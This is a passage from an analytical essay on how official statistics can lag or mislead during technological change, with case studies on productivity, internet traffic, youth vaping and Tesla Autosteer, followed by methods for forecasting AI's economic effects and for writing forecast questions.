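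His argument, as people usually tell it, also has a gap. The American Prospect points out that if the statistics understated productivity growth, they understated economic growth by the same amount. The economy could grow faster than economists thought, but it was already doing so, and it had no more spare capacity than before. Mismeasurement would justify lower rates only if it was getting worse, or if it meant that true inflation was lower than reported. The second was plausible because the suspected error was in the price indexes.

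Other things helped Greenspan too. A September 1996 report in the Mail & Guardian described colleagues who thought that insecure workers and weak unions were holding down wages, an explanation unrelated to computers. Import and commodity prices later fell as well. Some critics blame the low rates for feeding the stock-market bubble that burst in 2000. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth* records that Greenspan summed up the role of productivity in the Fed's decisions in a January 2004 speech, but by then he knew how his bet had turned out. Officials who cite him today as a reason to keep rates low during the AI boom are relying on a good guess that had only a partial argument behind it.

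### Internet traffic

The United States once had good statistics on internet traffic. The National Science Foundation paid for the main national network, NSFNET. The Merit Network ran it and published monthly traffic counts from 1988. These counts show traffic doubling about once a year in the early 1990s.

Then the government handed the network over to commercial carriers. Horvath (1995), in *Traffic stats show the transition is really happening!*, told network engineers that the counts had begun to fall in December 1994 because traffic was moving to the new networks. Merit said it would stop the reports by spring 1995. Anyone who used the last few months of counts to measure the internet would have seen a decline just as its fastest growth was starting.

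In *Post-NSFNET Statistics Collection*, Braun and Claffy (1997) warned that the public was losing its only statistics for a large national network. The new operators were struggling to keep their equipment running, and many small carriers considered data collection a luxury. Some of the newest switches could hardly collect such data.

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated on its second page that "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." Six pages later it credited the estimate to UUNET, a large carrier that would benefit if customers and investors believed it. The endnote cited a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, which sold software for handling heavy traffic. AP reported the rate as something that "the government said", treating a carrier's estimate as an official finding, although the department had admitted in the report's introduction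 that reliable statistics were hard to find.

In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1999), Coffman and Odlyzko found that the white paper used no data from after 1996. The white paper's claim had been true for a while. Traffic grew about a hundredfold in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought in millions of new users, but growth slowed to about 100% a year in 1997. Coffman and Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T, pieced this together from public exchange points, maps of carriers' networks and MCI's statements about its own traffic.

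The middle column below gives Coffman and Odlyzko's later estimates, from *Growth of the Internet* (2001). The last column starts from their 1996 figure and doubles it every 100 days, which multiplies it by about 12.5 each year.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | If traffic had doubled every 100 days after 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16.3 | |
| 1995 | Unknown | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
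| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000, the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* calculates that, had traffic grown at that rate from the end of 1994, each of 500 million users would have been moving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day.

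The Commerce Department could have noticed the problem in 1998. The same page that credits UUNET has a table showing that the number of computers connected to the internet grew by 52% in the year to July 1997. The report also says the number of users grew to about 2.5 times its earlier level during 1997. For traffic to grow to 12.5 times its earlier level, the average user would have had to move five times as much data as a year earlier, mostly over the same telephone lines.

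People in the industry made similar mistakes about their own networks. Odlyzko's *Internet traffic growth* points out that the chairman of London's main internet exchange claimed its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so", while the exchange's own statistics implied that doubling took more than 200 days. When the British academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in 1998, it announced that users were quickly filling the new link, but its daily logs show that traffic rose by less than a third.

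Carriers and investors acted on the 100-day figure. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, cited such growth to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand. Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate in July 2002 that demand had doubled every year, not every 100 days, and cited estimates that carriers had increased capacity 500-fold (Powell, 2002, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*). Traffic would take about two and a half years to match that increase if it doubled every 100 days, and nine years if it doubled every year.

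Powell said the telecommunications industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion in market value in two years. The wrong figure for traffic growth contributed by making reckless building look prudent, but it was not the only cause. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that the boom makes sense only in the context of new technology and new regulation, and Powell also mentioned the 1996 law that opened up the industry. Some companies also committed fraud.

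Two of the four reasons a series can move applied here. The official count fell because its reporters changed, and traffic did surge for two years. No official series existed to show when the surge ended. The internet research group CAIDA later remarked that true growth figures took five years to emerge because carriers would not release their data. But Coffman and Odlyzko first published their estimate in October 1998, six months after the Commerce report, so the lack of carrier data does not fully excuse the people who believed the claim.

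The growth rate in the old statistics, a doubling every year, was correct again from 1997 onwards. But someone who had extended it from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have forecast about 1,000 terabytes a month, between 19 and 34 times too low, because the two exceptional years permanently raised the level.

### Teenagers and e-cigarettes

The US government measures teenage smoking and vaping with the National Youth Tobacco Survey, which questions roughly 20,000 pupils each spring. In the 2015 survey, 16.0% of high-school pupils had used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days, and in 2016 the figure was 11.3%. The CDC published the 2016 result in June 2017 and welcomed the fall.

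Six weeks later, on 28 July 2017, the FDA postponed its review of e-cigarettes, giving makers of products already on sale until August 2022, instead of 2018, to apply for approval. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the agency, wanted time to write clearer rules and thought e-cigarettes might help adults give up smoking. The survey gave him no cause to worry about teenagers, though it was not his stated reason for the delay.

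| Survey year | High-school pupils who had vaped in the past 30 days | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16.0% | April 2016 |
| 2016 | 11.3% | June 2017 |
| 2017 | 11.7% | June 2018 |
| 2018 | 20.8% | November 2018 |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Late 2019 |

The survey's figure for high-school pupils fell in 2016 and stayed level in 2017. People often describe the survey as showing a decline in both years, but only the younger pupils' figure fell twice. The rise in 2018 was 78%.

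The drop in 2016 was probably real, since Monitoring the Future, a separate survey of pupils run by the University of Michigan, also showed one. But by July 2017 the drop was more than a year old, and teenagers had begun to take up Juul, a small device that looks like a USB stick. In October 2018, CDC researchers published an analysis of shop sales data showing that Juul had sold 2.2 million devices in 2016 and 16.2 million in 2017. Investment analysts had been buying the same kind of data and reading it within weeks of the sales.

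Of the four reasons, a change in the world clearly applies here. The questionnaire may have added to the delay, since it did not list Juul among its example brands until 2019 and some teenagers did not think of "juuling" as using an e-cigarette. That omission would make the 2018 figure too low, so it can't explain the rise. The next increase, to 27.5% in 2019, is harder to interpret because the survey added Juul to its examples that year and also moved from paper to computers.

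In September 2018 Gottlieb called teenage vaping an epidemic and acknowledged that it had already been emerging when he announced the delay. In 2019 a federal judge ruled the delay unlawful and ordered companies to apply within ten months.

The postponement could not have caused the 2018 figure, because pupils answered that survey in the spring and, even under the old timetable, makers would have had until November 2018 to apply. It could have affected only what happened afterwards. Because its data were old, however, the agency lost about a year in which it might have restricted flavours or sales to minors.

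### Tesla's Autosteer

In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, with its Autopilot system on, hit a lorry crossing the road. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated, found no defect and closed the case in January 2017 without ordering a recall. In its closing report, NHTSA also wrote that after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, the rate of crashes with an air-bag deployment fell by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles.

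After another driver died in California in March 2018, Tesla defended itself by reminding the public that the US government had found a reduction of as much as 40%.

The crash and mileage data came from Tesla, and NHTSA did not publish them. Quality Control Systems, a small statistical consultancy, sued for them under freedom-of-information law and published its analysis in February 2019. Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars in the data had complete mileage for the periods before and after Autosteer. For many of the others, some miles could not be assigned to either period, and NHTSA had left those miles out. The missing miles were concentrated in cars with little or no recorded driving before Autosteer.

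A small example shows why that matters. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before an update and 10,000 miles after it, and have ten crashes in each period. The true rate is one crash per million miles both times. Now suppose the earlier mileage is missing for 400 of the cars, and an analyst counts those miles as zero but keeps the crashes. The rate before the update becomes

10 crashes / 6 million miles ≈ 1.67 per million

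and the update seems to have cut crashes by 40%, although it did nothing.

Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate was 59% higher after Autosteer. This doesn't prove that Autosteer was dangerous, because the group was only 13% of the fleet and may not have been typical, and crashes with air-bag deployments are rare. Tesla objected that the consultancy had discarded most of the data. But the discarded cars lacked the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, which undermines the 40% figure as well.

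Even with complete mileage data, NHTSA's comparison would have shown less than most people assumed, because it compared cars before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, whether or not the driver was using it at the time of the crash. The agency explained in 2018 that it had made only a "cursory" comparison to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more, and had not assessed how well the feature worked.

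Coverage comes closest of the four reasons. The same cars were in both periods, but the count of their miles was much less complete in the first period.

### The jobs that did not disappear

In September 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to rate 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of American workers were in jobs at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

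Newspapers, consultants and politicians repeated the 47% for years, often as a forecast of unemployment. The official record moved the other way.

| United States | September 2013 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 7.2% | 3.5%, the lowest since 1969 |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job | About 76% | About 80% |
| Jobs on payrolls | About 136 million | About 151 million |

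Unemployment can also fall because people give up looking for work, but the second row shows that this was not the main explanation. The payroll figures were timely, and later corrections were far too small to change the conclusion. Productivity growth was also slow, which is hard to reconcile with machines taking over large numbers of jobs. Long-distance lorry driving, which Frey and Osborne rated 79% likely to be automatable, employed more people in 2019 than in 2013.

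Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might become able to do, and said explicitly that they were not predicting how many jobs would be lost. Their estimate also covered two decades, to 2033, so six good years for employment could not refute it. Those years do count against the forecasts of mass unemployment by 2020 that other people drew from their number.

In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD, also gave an early reason to doubt the number itself. They looked at the tasks that individual workers do instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. For example, a bookkeeper who spends half the day talking to clients is harder to replace than the average description of bookkeeping implies.

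Little policy was based on the forecast, which is partly why the episode is less well known than the others. The European Parliament rejected a proposed tax on robots in February 2017. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5%, and treated the fall in unemployment as real.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What went wrong | A check available at the time | Wait for a better figure |
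|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, 1996 | Price indexes, and software not counted as investment | Wages, prices and profits | About three years |
| Internet traffic, 1998 | The official series had ended and an old growth rate took its place | Growth in users and connected computers | Six months, though few people noticed |
| E-cigarettes, 2017 | Survey answers over a year old | Sales data | 16 months |
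| Autosteer, 2017 | Missing mileage | The number of cars with complete records | Two years |
| Automation, 2013–19 | Nothing important in the official record | Not needed | None |

Official figures understated productivity and teenage vaping but overstated internet growth and the benefit of Autosteer. A forecaster therefore can't correct for a new technology by always adjusting the official figure upward.

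Three of the checks used existing data, and in two cases the data were private. Market-research firms owned the sales figures, and Tesla's mileage became public only after a lawsuit. Greenspan's check used public statistics, but it could show only that the productivity figure was wrong, not by how much.

The internet case is the closest to the surge in software flaws, though the errors ran in opposite directions. Both groups of forecasters assumed that the last rate they had measured would continue. Carriers kept projecting a brief burst of growth for years after it had ended, while the CVE forecasters of May 2026 projected that slow growth would continue when a burst was coming. November's count was flat, so forecasters who project the summer's growth into 2027 could repeat the carriers' mistake.

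These cases don't show how often official figures mislead, because historians and journalists write about the figures that went wrong. The monthly payroll count usually needs only a small yearly correction, and the tobacco survey showed the 2018 surge within months. A fair estimate would need a list of decisions drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out. That list would include the four failures above and a great many uneventful cases.

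The same selection makes people who overrule statistics look better than they should. Greenspan is famous for doubting a productivity figure and being right. Federal Reserve officials also doubted one in the early 1970s. They expected output per hour to return soon to its fast post-war growth, so they overestimated the economy's spare capacity. The slowdown was real and lasted two decades. The economist Athanasios Orphanides, who reconstructed the estimates they were using, argues that this mistake helped cause the inflation of the 1970s.

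## Combining late records and early signals in a forecast

A forecaster who expects AI to have a large effect can blame every flat statistic on delay, much as Federal Reserve officials in the early 1970s expected productivity growth to recover soon. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, limits how long the forecaster can keep doing this. To use it, the forecaster has to state how likely the evidence would be under each explanation.

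### How much a flat series should count

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster starts with even odds between a large and a small AI effect on some official series, such as productivity. The series reacts slowly, so a large effect would still leave it flat at 12 months with probability 0.8. A small effect would leave it flat with probability 0.95. If the series is flat at 12 months, the chance of a large effect is

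(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

A year of flat data has hardly changed the forecast, but a large effect should usually be visible by 24 months. If the probability of flat data despite a large effect has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 by then, and the probability without one is still 0.95, a second flat year lowers the chance of a large effect to 17%.

A rise in the first year would have been much stronger evidence. It has a probability of 0.2 if the effect is large and 0.05 if it is small, so it would have increased the chance of a large effect from 50% to 80%.

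The results depend on the 0.8 and the 0.2, which describe how long the forecaster expects the lag to be. If at 24 months the forecaster decides the lag must be longer than they thought and keeps using 0.8, the answer stays at 46%. They can do this every year, so "it has not shown up yet" can never be refuted. They should therefore write both figures down before the data arrive, and revise them later only for a reason other than the flat series itself, such as news that the agency's reviewers have slowed down.

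Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI to take five to eight years to show up clearly in the productivity data, compared with 15 for computers. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that means between late 2027 and late 2030. Flat productivity would therefore be evidence against his forecast in 2031, but not in 2026.

The economist and Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics, according to Khanna (2026) in *Now you see it, now you don’t*. Flat statistics can't refute this view. In the example, it amounts to using 0.95 for both effects, so the odds stay even forever. Spence may be right, but a forecaster would have to test his view on something else, such as wealth inequality, which he also thinks AI could widen.

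Early signals go into the same calculation. Suppose a capability test jumps 75% of the time when a large effect is coming and 25% of the time when it isn't, like the invented indicator with nine false alarms. A jump then triples the odds. Together with 12 flat months, the odds of a large effect become

1 × (0.8 / 0.95) × 3 ≈ 2.5 to 1

or 72%. If the series is still flat at 24 months, the chance drops to 39%, so the late record ends up outweighing the early signal.

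Multiplying like this works only if the signals are independent given the size of the effect. Usage data and counts of new apps might both jump because one company launched one product. Counting those jumps as two signals would raise the probability from 72% to 88% because of a single event.

### The dispute over modest statistics

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that human and organisational change limits the pace of its effects more than capability does. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. On this view, modest statistics reflect modest effects so far, because most institutions have not yet changed how they work.

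Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on jobs and productivity look small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI. They also think most of the transition is still ahead.

Others think the records lag behind a change that is already under way. Messer, who founded an AI company, writes that businesses in its network make mistakes with AI and still "see the fixes land in weeks instead of years". In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Andrew McAfee reports a colleague's view that the AI now showing up in the statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s. McAfee writes that generative AI is still too new to appear there, but that "it will." He and his frequent co-author Erik Brynjolfsson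 co-founded a firm that helps companies adopt AI, so they and Messer all gain if businesses believe them.

Brynjolfsson also thinks AI has started to show up in the productivity figures. He believes the economy is moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", though he wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was less sure that AI follows a J-curve at all.

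Both camps accept that reorganising a company is slow, but they disagree about how much has already happened, so they should expect different things.

| Observation | If organisations set the pace | If the records trail a change under way |
|---|---|---|
| Later versions of the 2025 and 2026 productivity figures | About the same as the first versions | Higher than the first versions |
| How intensively firms use AI today | Lightly in most firms | Already heavily in many firms |
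| New and old firms in the same industry | New firms pull ahead, since they have no old routines to change | Both already show gains in their own accounts |

The first row tests only the claim that the data are late. If firms are making the hidden investments that the J-curve describes, later revisions of the data will not include them unless statisticians change the rules, as they did for software in 1999. For the second row, Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which favours the first camp for now.

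Evidence from the most exposed industries doesn't show which of the two camps is right, because both would expect gains there first. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. Some of the measured growth may disappear in February 2027, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects an undercount of about 3% in the sector's jobs.

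The best attempt to fix the rules in advance comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of a transformation at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. The researchers simulate how each indicator would have moved if it had fluctuated as usual around its 2010 level. A current value in the top fifth of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, one in the top twentieth as strong evidence, and one in the bottom fifth as evidence against.

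On 1 July 2026 six indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The researchers found "no decisive evidence". By chance alone, two or three of the twelve should land in the top fifth, so six seems high. But the two strong readings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, both continued a long upward trend. The researchers deliberately count a persistent trend as evidence, so these two readings are only weak evidence about AI in particular. Growth in output and in productivity was neutral, which doesn't contradict Brynjolfsson's claim about 2025, because growth of 2.7% would be good but not on the scale of an industrial revolution.

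### A working procedure

The steps below use a practical question: how many CVE records will CNAs publish from January to March 2027?

The first step is to find what limits the count. If the people who check and publish records are at capacity, new discoveries will lengthen their queues and leave the count near November's 17,000 a month. If they have time to spare, the count will rise or fall with discoveries. Waiting times and queue lengths are the best guide to which is true, where organisations publish them.

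The next step is to split the series by reporter, because a total can hide a small part that is growing fast. Suppose CNAs publish 5,300 records a month, of which 5,000 come from organisations with steady output and 300 from a few whose output doubles every two months. The total grows by only 2.3% in the first month, and extending that rate gives about 6,400 records a month after eight months. Forecasting the parts separately gives 5,000 + 4,800 = 9,800. In May, Gamblin broke the growth down by CNA but fitted his projection for the year to the total.

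Saving a dated copy of the data with every forecast also helps, because without old copies nobody can measure how much a series usually changes after publication. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps old versions of economic series in an archive called ALFRED, but for many other records the forecaster has to download the file.

The correction for delay depends on which date orders the series. Series ordered by event date need the chain ladder or a related method. The CVE total is ordered by publication date, so the calendar matters more. Epoch AI counted about 3,290 records in the first five days of December, or 660 a day, which is 15% above November's average. But those days ran from Tuesday to Saturday. Gamblin found that CNAs published 42.8% of records on Tuesdays and Wednesdays and only 8.1% at weekends, so those five days usually have about 80% of a week's records. Adjusted for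 this, the rate is about 590 a day, only 3% above November's. This adjustment doesn't account for Microsoft's monthly patch day, which falls on 8 December.

The forecaster then has to allow for a break in trend. FIRST's update and Gamblin's projection both missed one in 2026. A simple way is to write down several possible paths and give each a weight. The weights here are illustrative.

| Path from November's level | Weight | Records, January to March 2027 |
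|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | about 52,000 |
| Growth of 10% a month | 25% | about 69,000 |
| Decline of 10% a month | 25% | about 38,000 |

A forecaster who considered only the first path and expected a typical error of 10% would give a 90% interval of about 43,000 to 60,000. With all three paths and the same error around each, the interval is about 35,000 to 75,000, more than twice as wide, because it allows for a change in the trend.

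Past errors are a good check on whether a forecast interval is wide enough. The Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* tested how well past productivity growth predicts the next five years. For American business outside farming, projections from the previous five years missed by an average of 0.86 percentage points, and using 40 years of history reduced the average miss only to 0.76. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average miss of 0.86 implies a 90% interval of about 1.8 points either way. The interval around a projection of 2% annual growth would then run from 0.2% to 3.8%, too wide to distinguish an AI effect of a few tenths of a point from ordinary forecast error.

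### Writing questions on figures that change

A forecasting question about an official series has to specify which version counts and on what date. One question on the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether US labour productivity growth for 2025, "as measured by the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics", would be 2% or above. Metaculus' *Longbets series* (2020) gives the forecast as 42%, from 38 forecasters. The wording doesn't specify whether the first estimate or a revised one counts, and the scheduled resolution date, 1 January 2026, came weeks before the Bureau could have published anything on the fourth quarter.

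The choice of data version could easily have decided the answer. The payroll correction of February 2026 cut 2025 job growth by 403,000, about 0.25% of all jobs. If hours were revised down in proportion and output stayed the same, an estimate of 1.8% productivity growth over the year would have risen to about 2.05%, changing the answer from "no" to "yes".

Questions about long periods are less sensitive to ordinary revisions. Brynjolfsson has a bet with the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth in private business outside farming will average over 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus' *Long Bets series* put his chances at 66%. Over nearly ten years, a 0.5% error in the final level of productivity moves the average by only 0.05 percentage points. A change of definition, like the one for software in 1999, could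 move it much more.

A better model is *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the terms of a wager in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, measured up to a year earlier. The odds are four to one, which implies a 20% chance. The terms deal with most of the problems in advance:

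- They name the exact series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP.
- Any release that shows a qualifying quarter settles the bet at once, and later revisions don't reopen it.
- If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the Bureau's third estimate for that quarter decides.
- Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.
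- A neutral arbiter rules if the Bureau abandons the series or the two sides disagree.

The terms have no specific rule for a change in what counts as GDP, so a dispute over that would go to the arbiter. Another bet, *Explosive Growth Bet*, pays out if either world output or world energy use exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043. Energy use is harder to redefine than output, but adding it as a second trigger also gives one side another way to win.

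If a forecast question about AI uses a vague category, it can resolve for reasons unrelated to AI. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling discusses a bet that no "occupational category" at the Bureau of Labor Statistics will lose half its jobs by February 2029. He points out that some tiny sub-category might go from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Suppose each category has an independent one in 1,000 chance of halving for reasons unrelated to AI, such as reclassification. The chance that at least one halves is then 2% with 20 broad categories and 55% with 800 narrow ones.

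Following these lessons, the CVE question could be "Will more than 52,000 CVE records have a publication date from 1 January to 31 March 2027, in the CVE Program's public list as downloaded on 15 April 2027, leaving out rejected records?" The question also needs a rule for what happens if definitions change. One option is to use a count under the old rules if the programme still supplies one, and otherwise to cancel the question. Cancelling is frustrating, but better than having someone choose a new definition after seeing the data.

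When no official series can settle a question, question writers sometimes use a panel's later judgement instead. Forecasters are then predicting the panel's answers, which is easy to misreport. If they are all certain that 30% of the panel will call AI progress "rapid" in 2030, they are not giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute made an error over this kind of framing in its expert survey, and a reader comment under its *Introducing LEAP* thanks it for revising the report.

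### How forecasts have turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast long-term risks. Some were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, and others were subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

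EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four crowd-forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

AI itself has been harder to predict. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, that experts had also been too slow, and that leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. He says his own forecasts were also too low. But a forecaster who now expects faster progress shouldn't automatically expect faster growth in official statistics, since capabilities have to pass through every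 stage between a test result and a published figure.

Records of forecasting accuracy are also right-truncated, because the questions that have resolved are mostly those with quick answers, while questions about slow effects on the economy are still open. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use its 2030 questions to study how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over five to eight, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Until those results are in, a good record on short-term questions is only weak evidence that someone can predict how long AI will take to show up in productivity.
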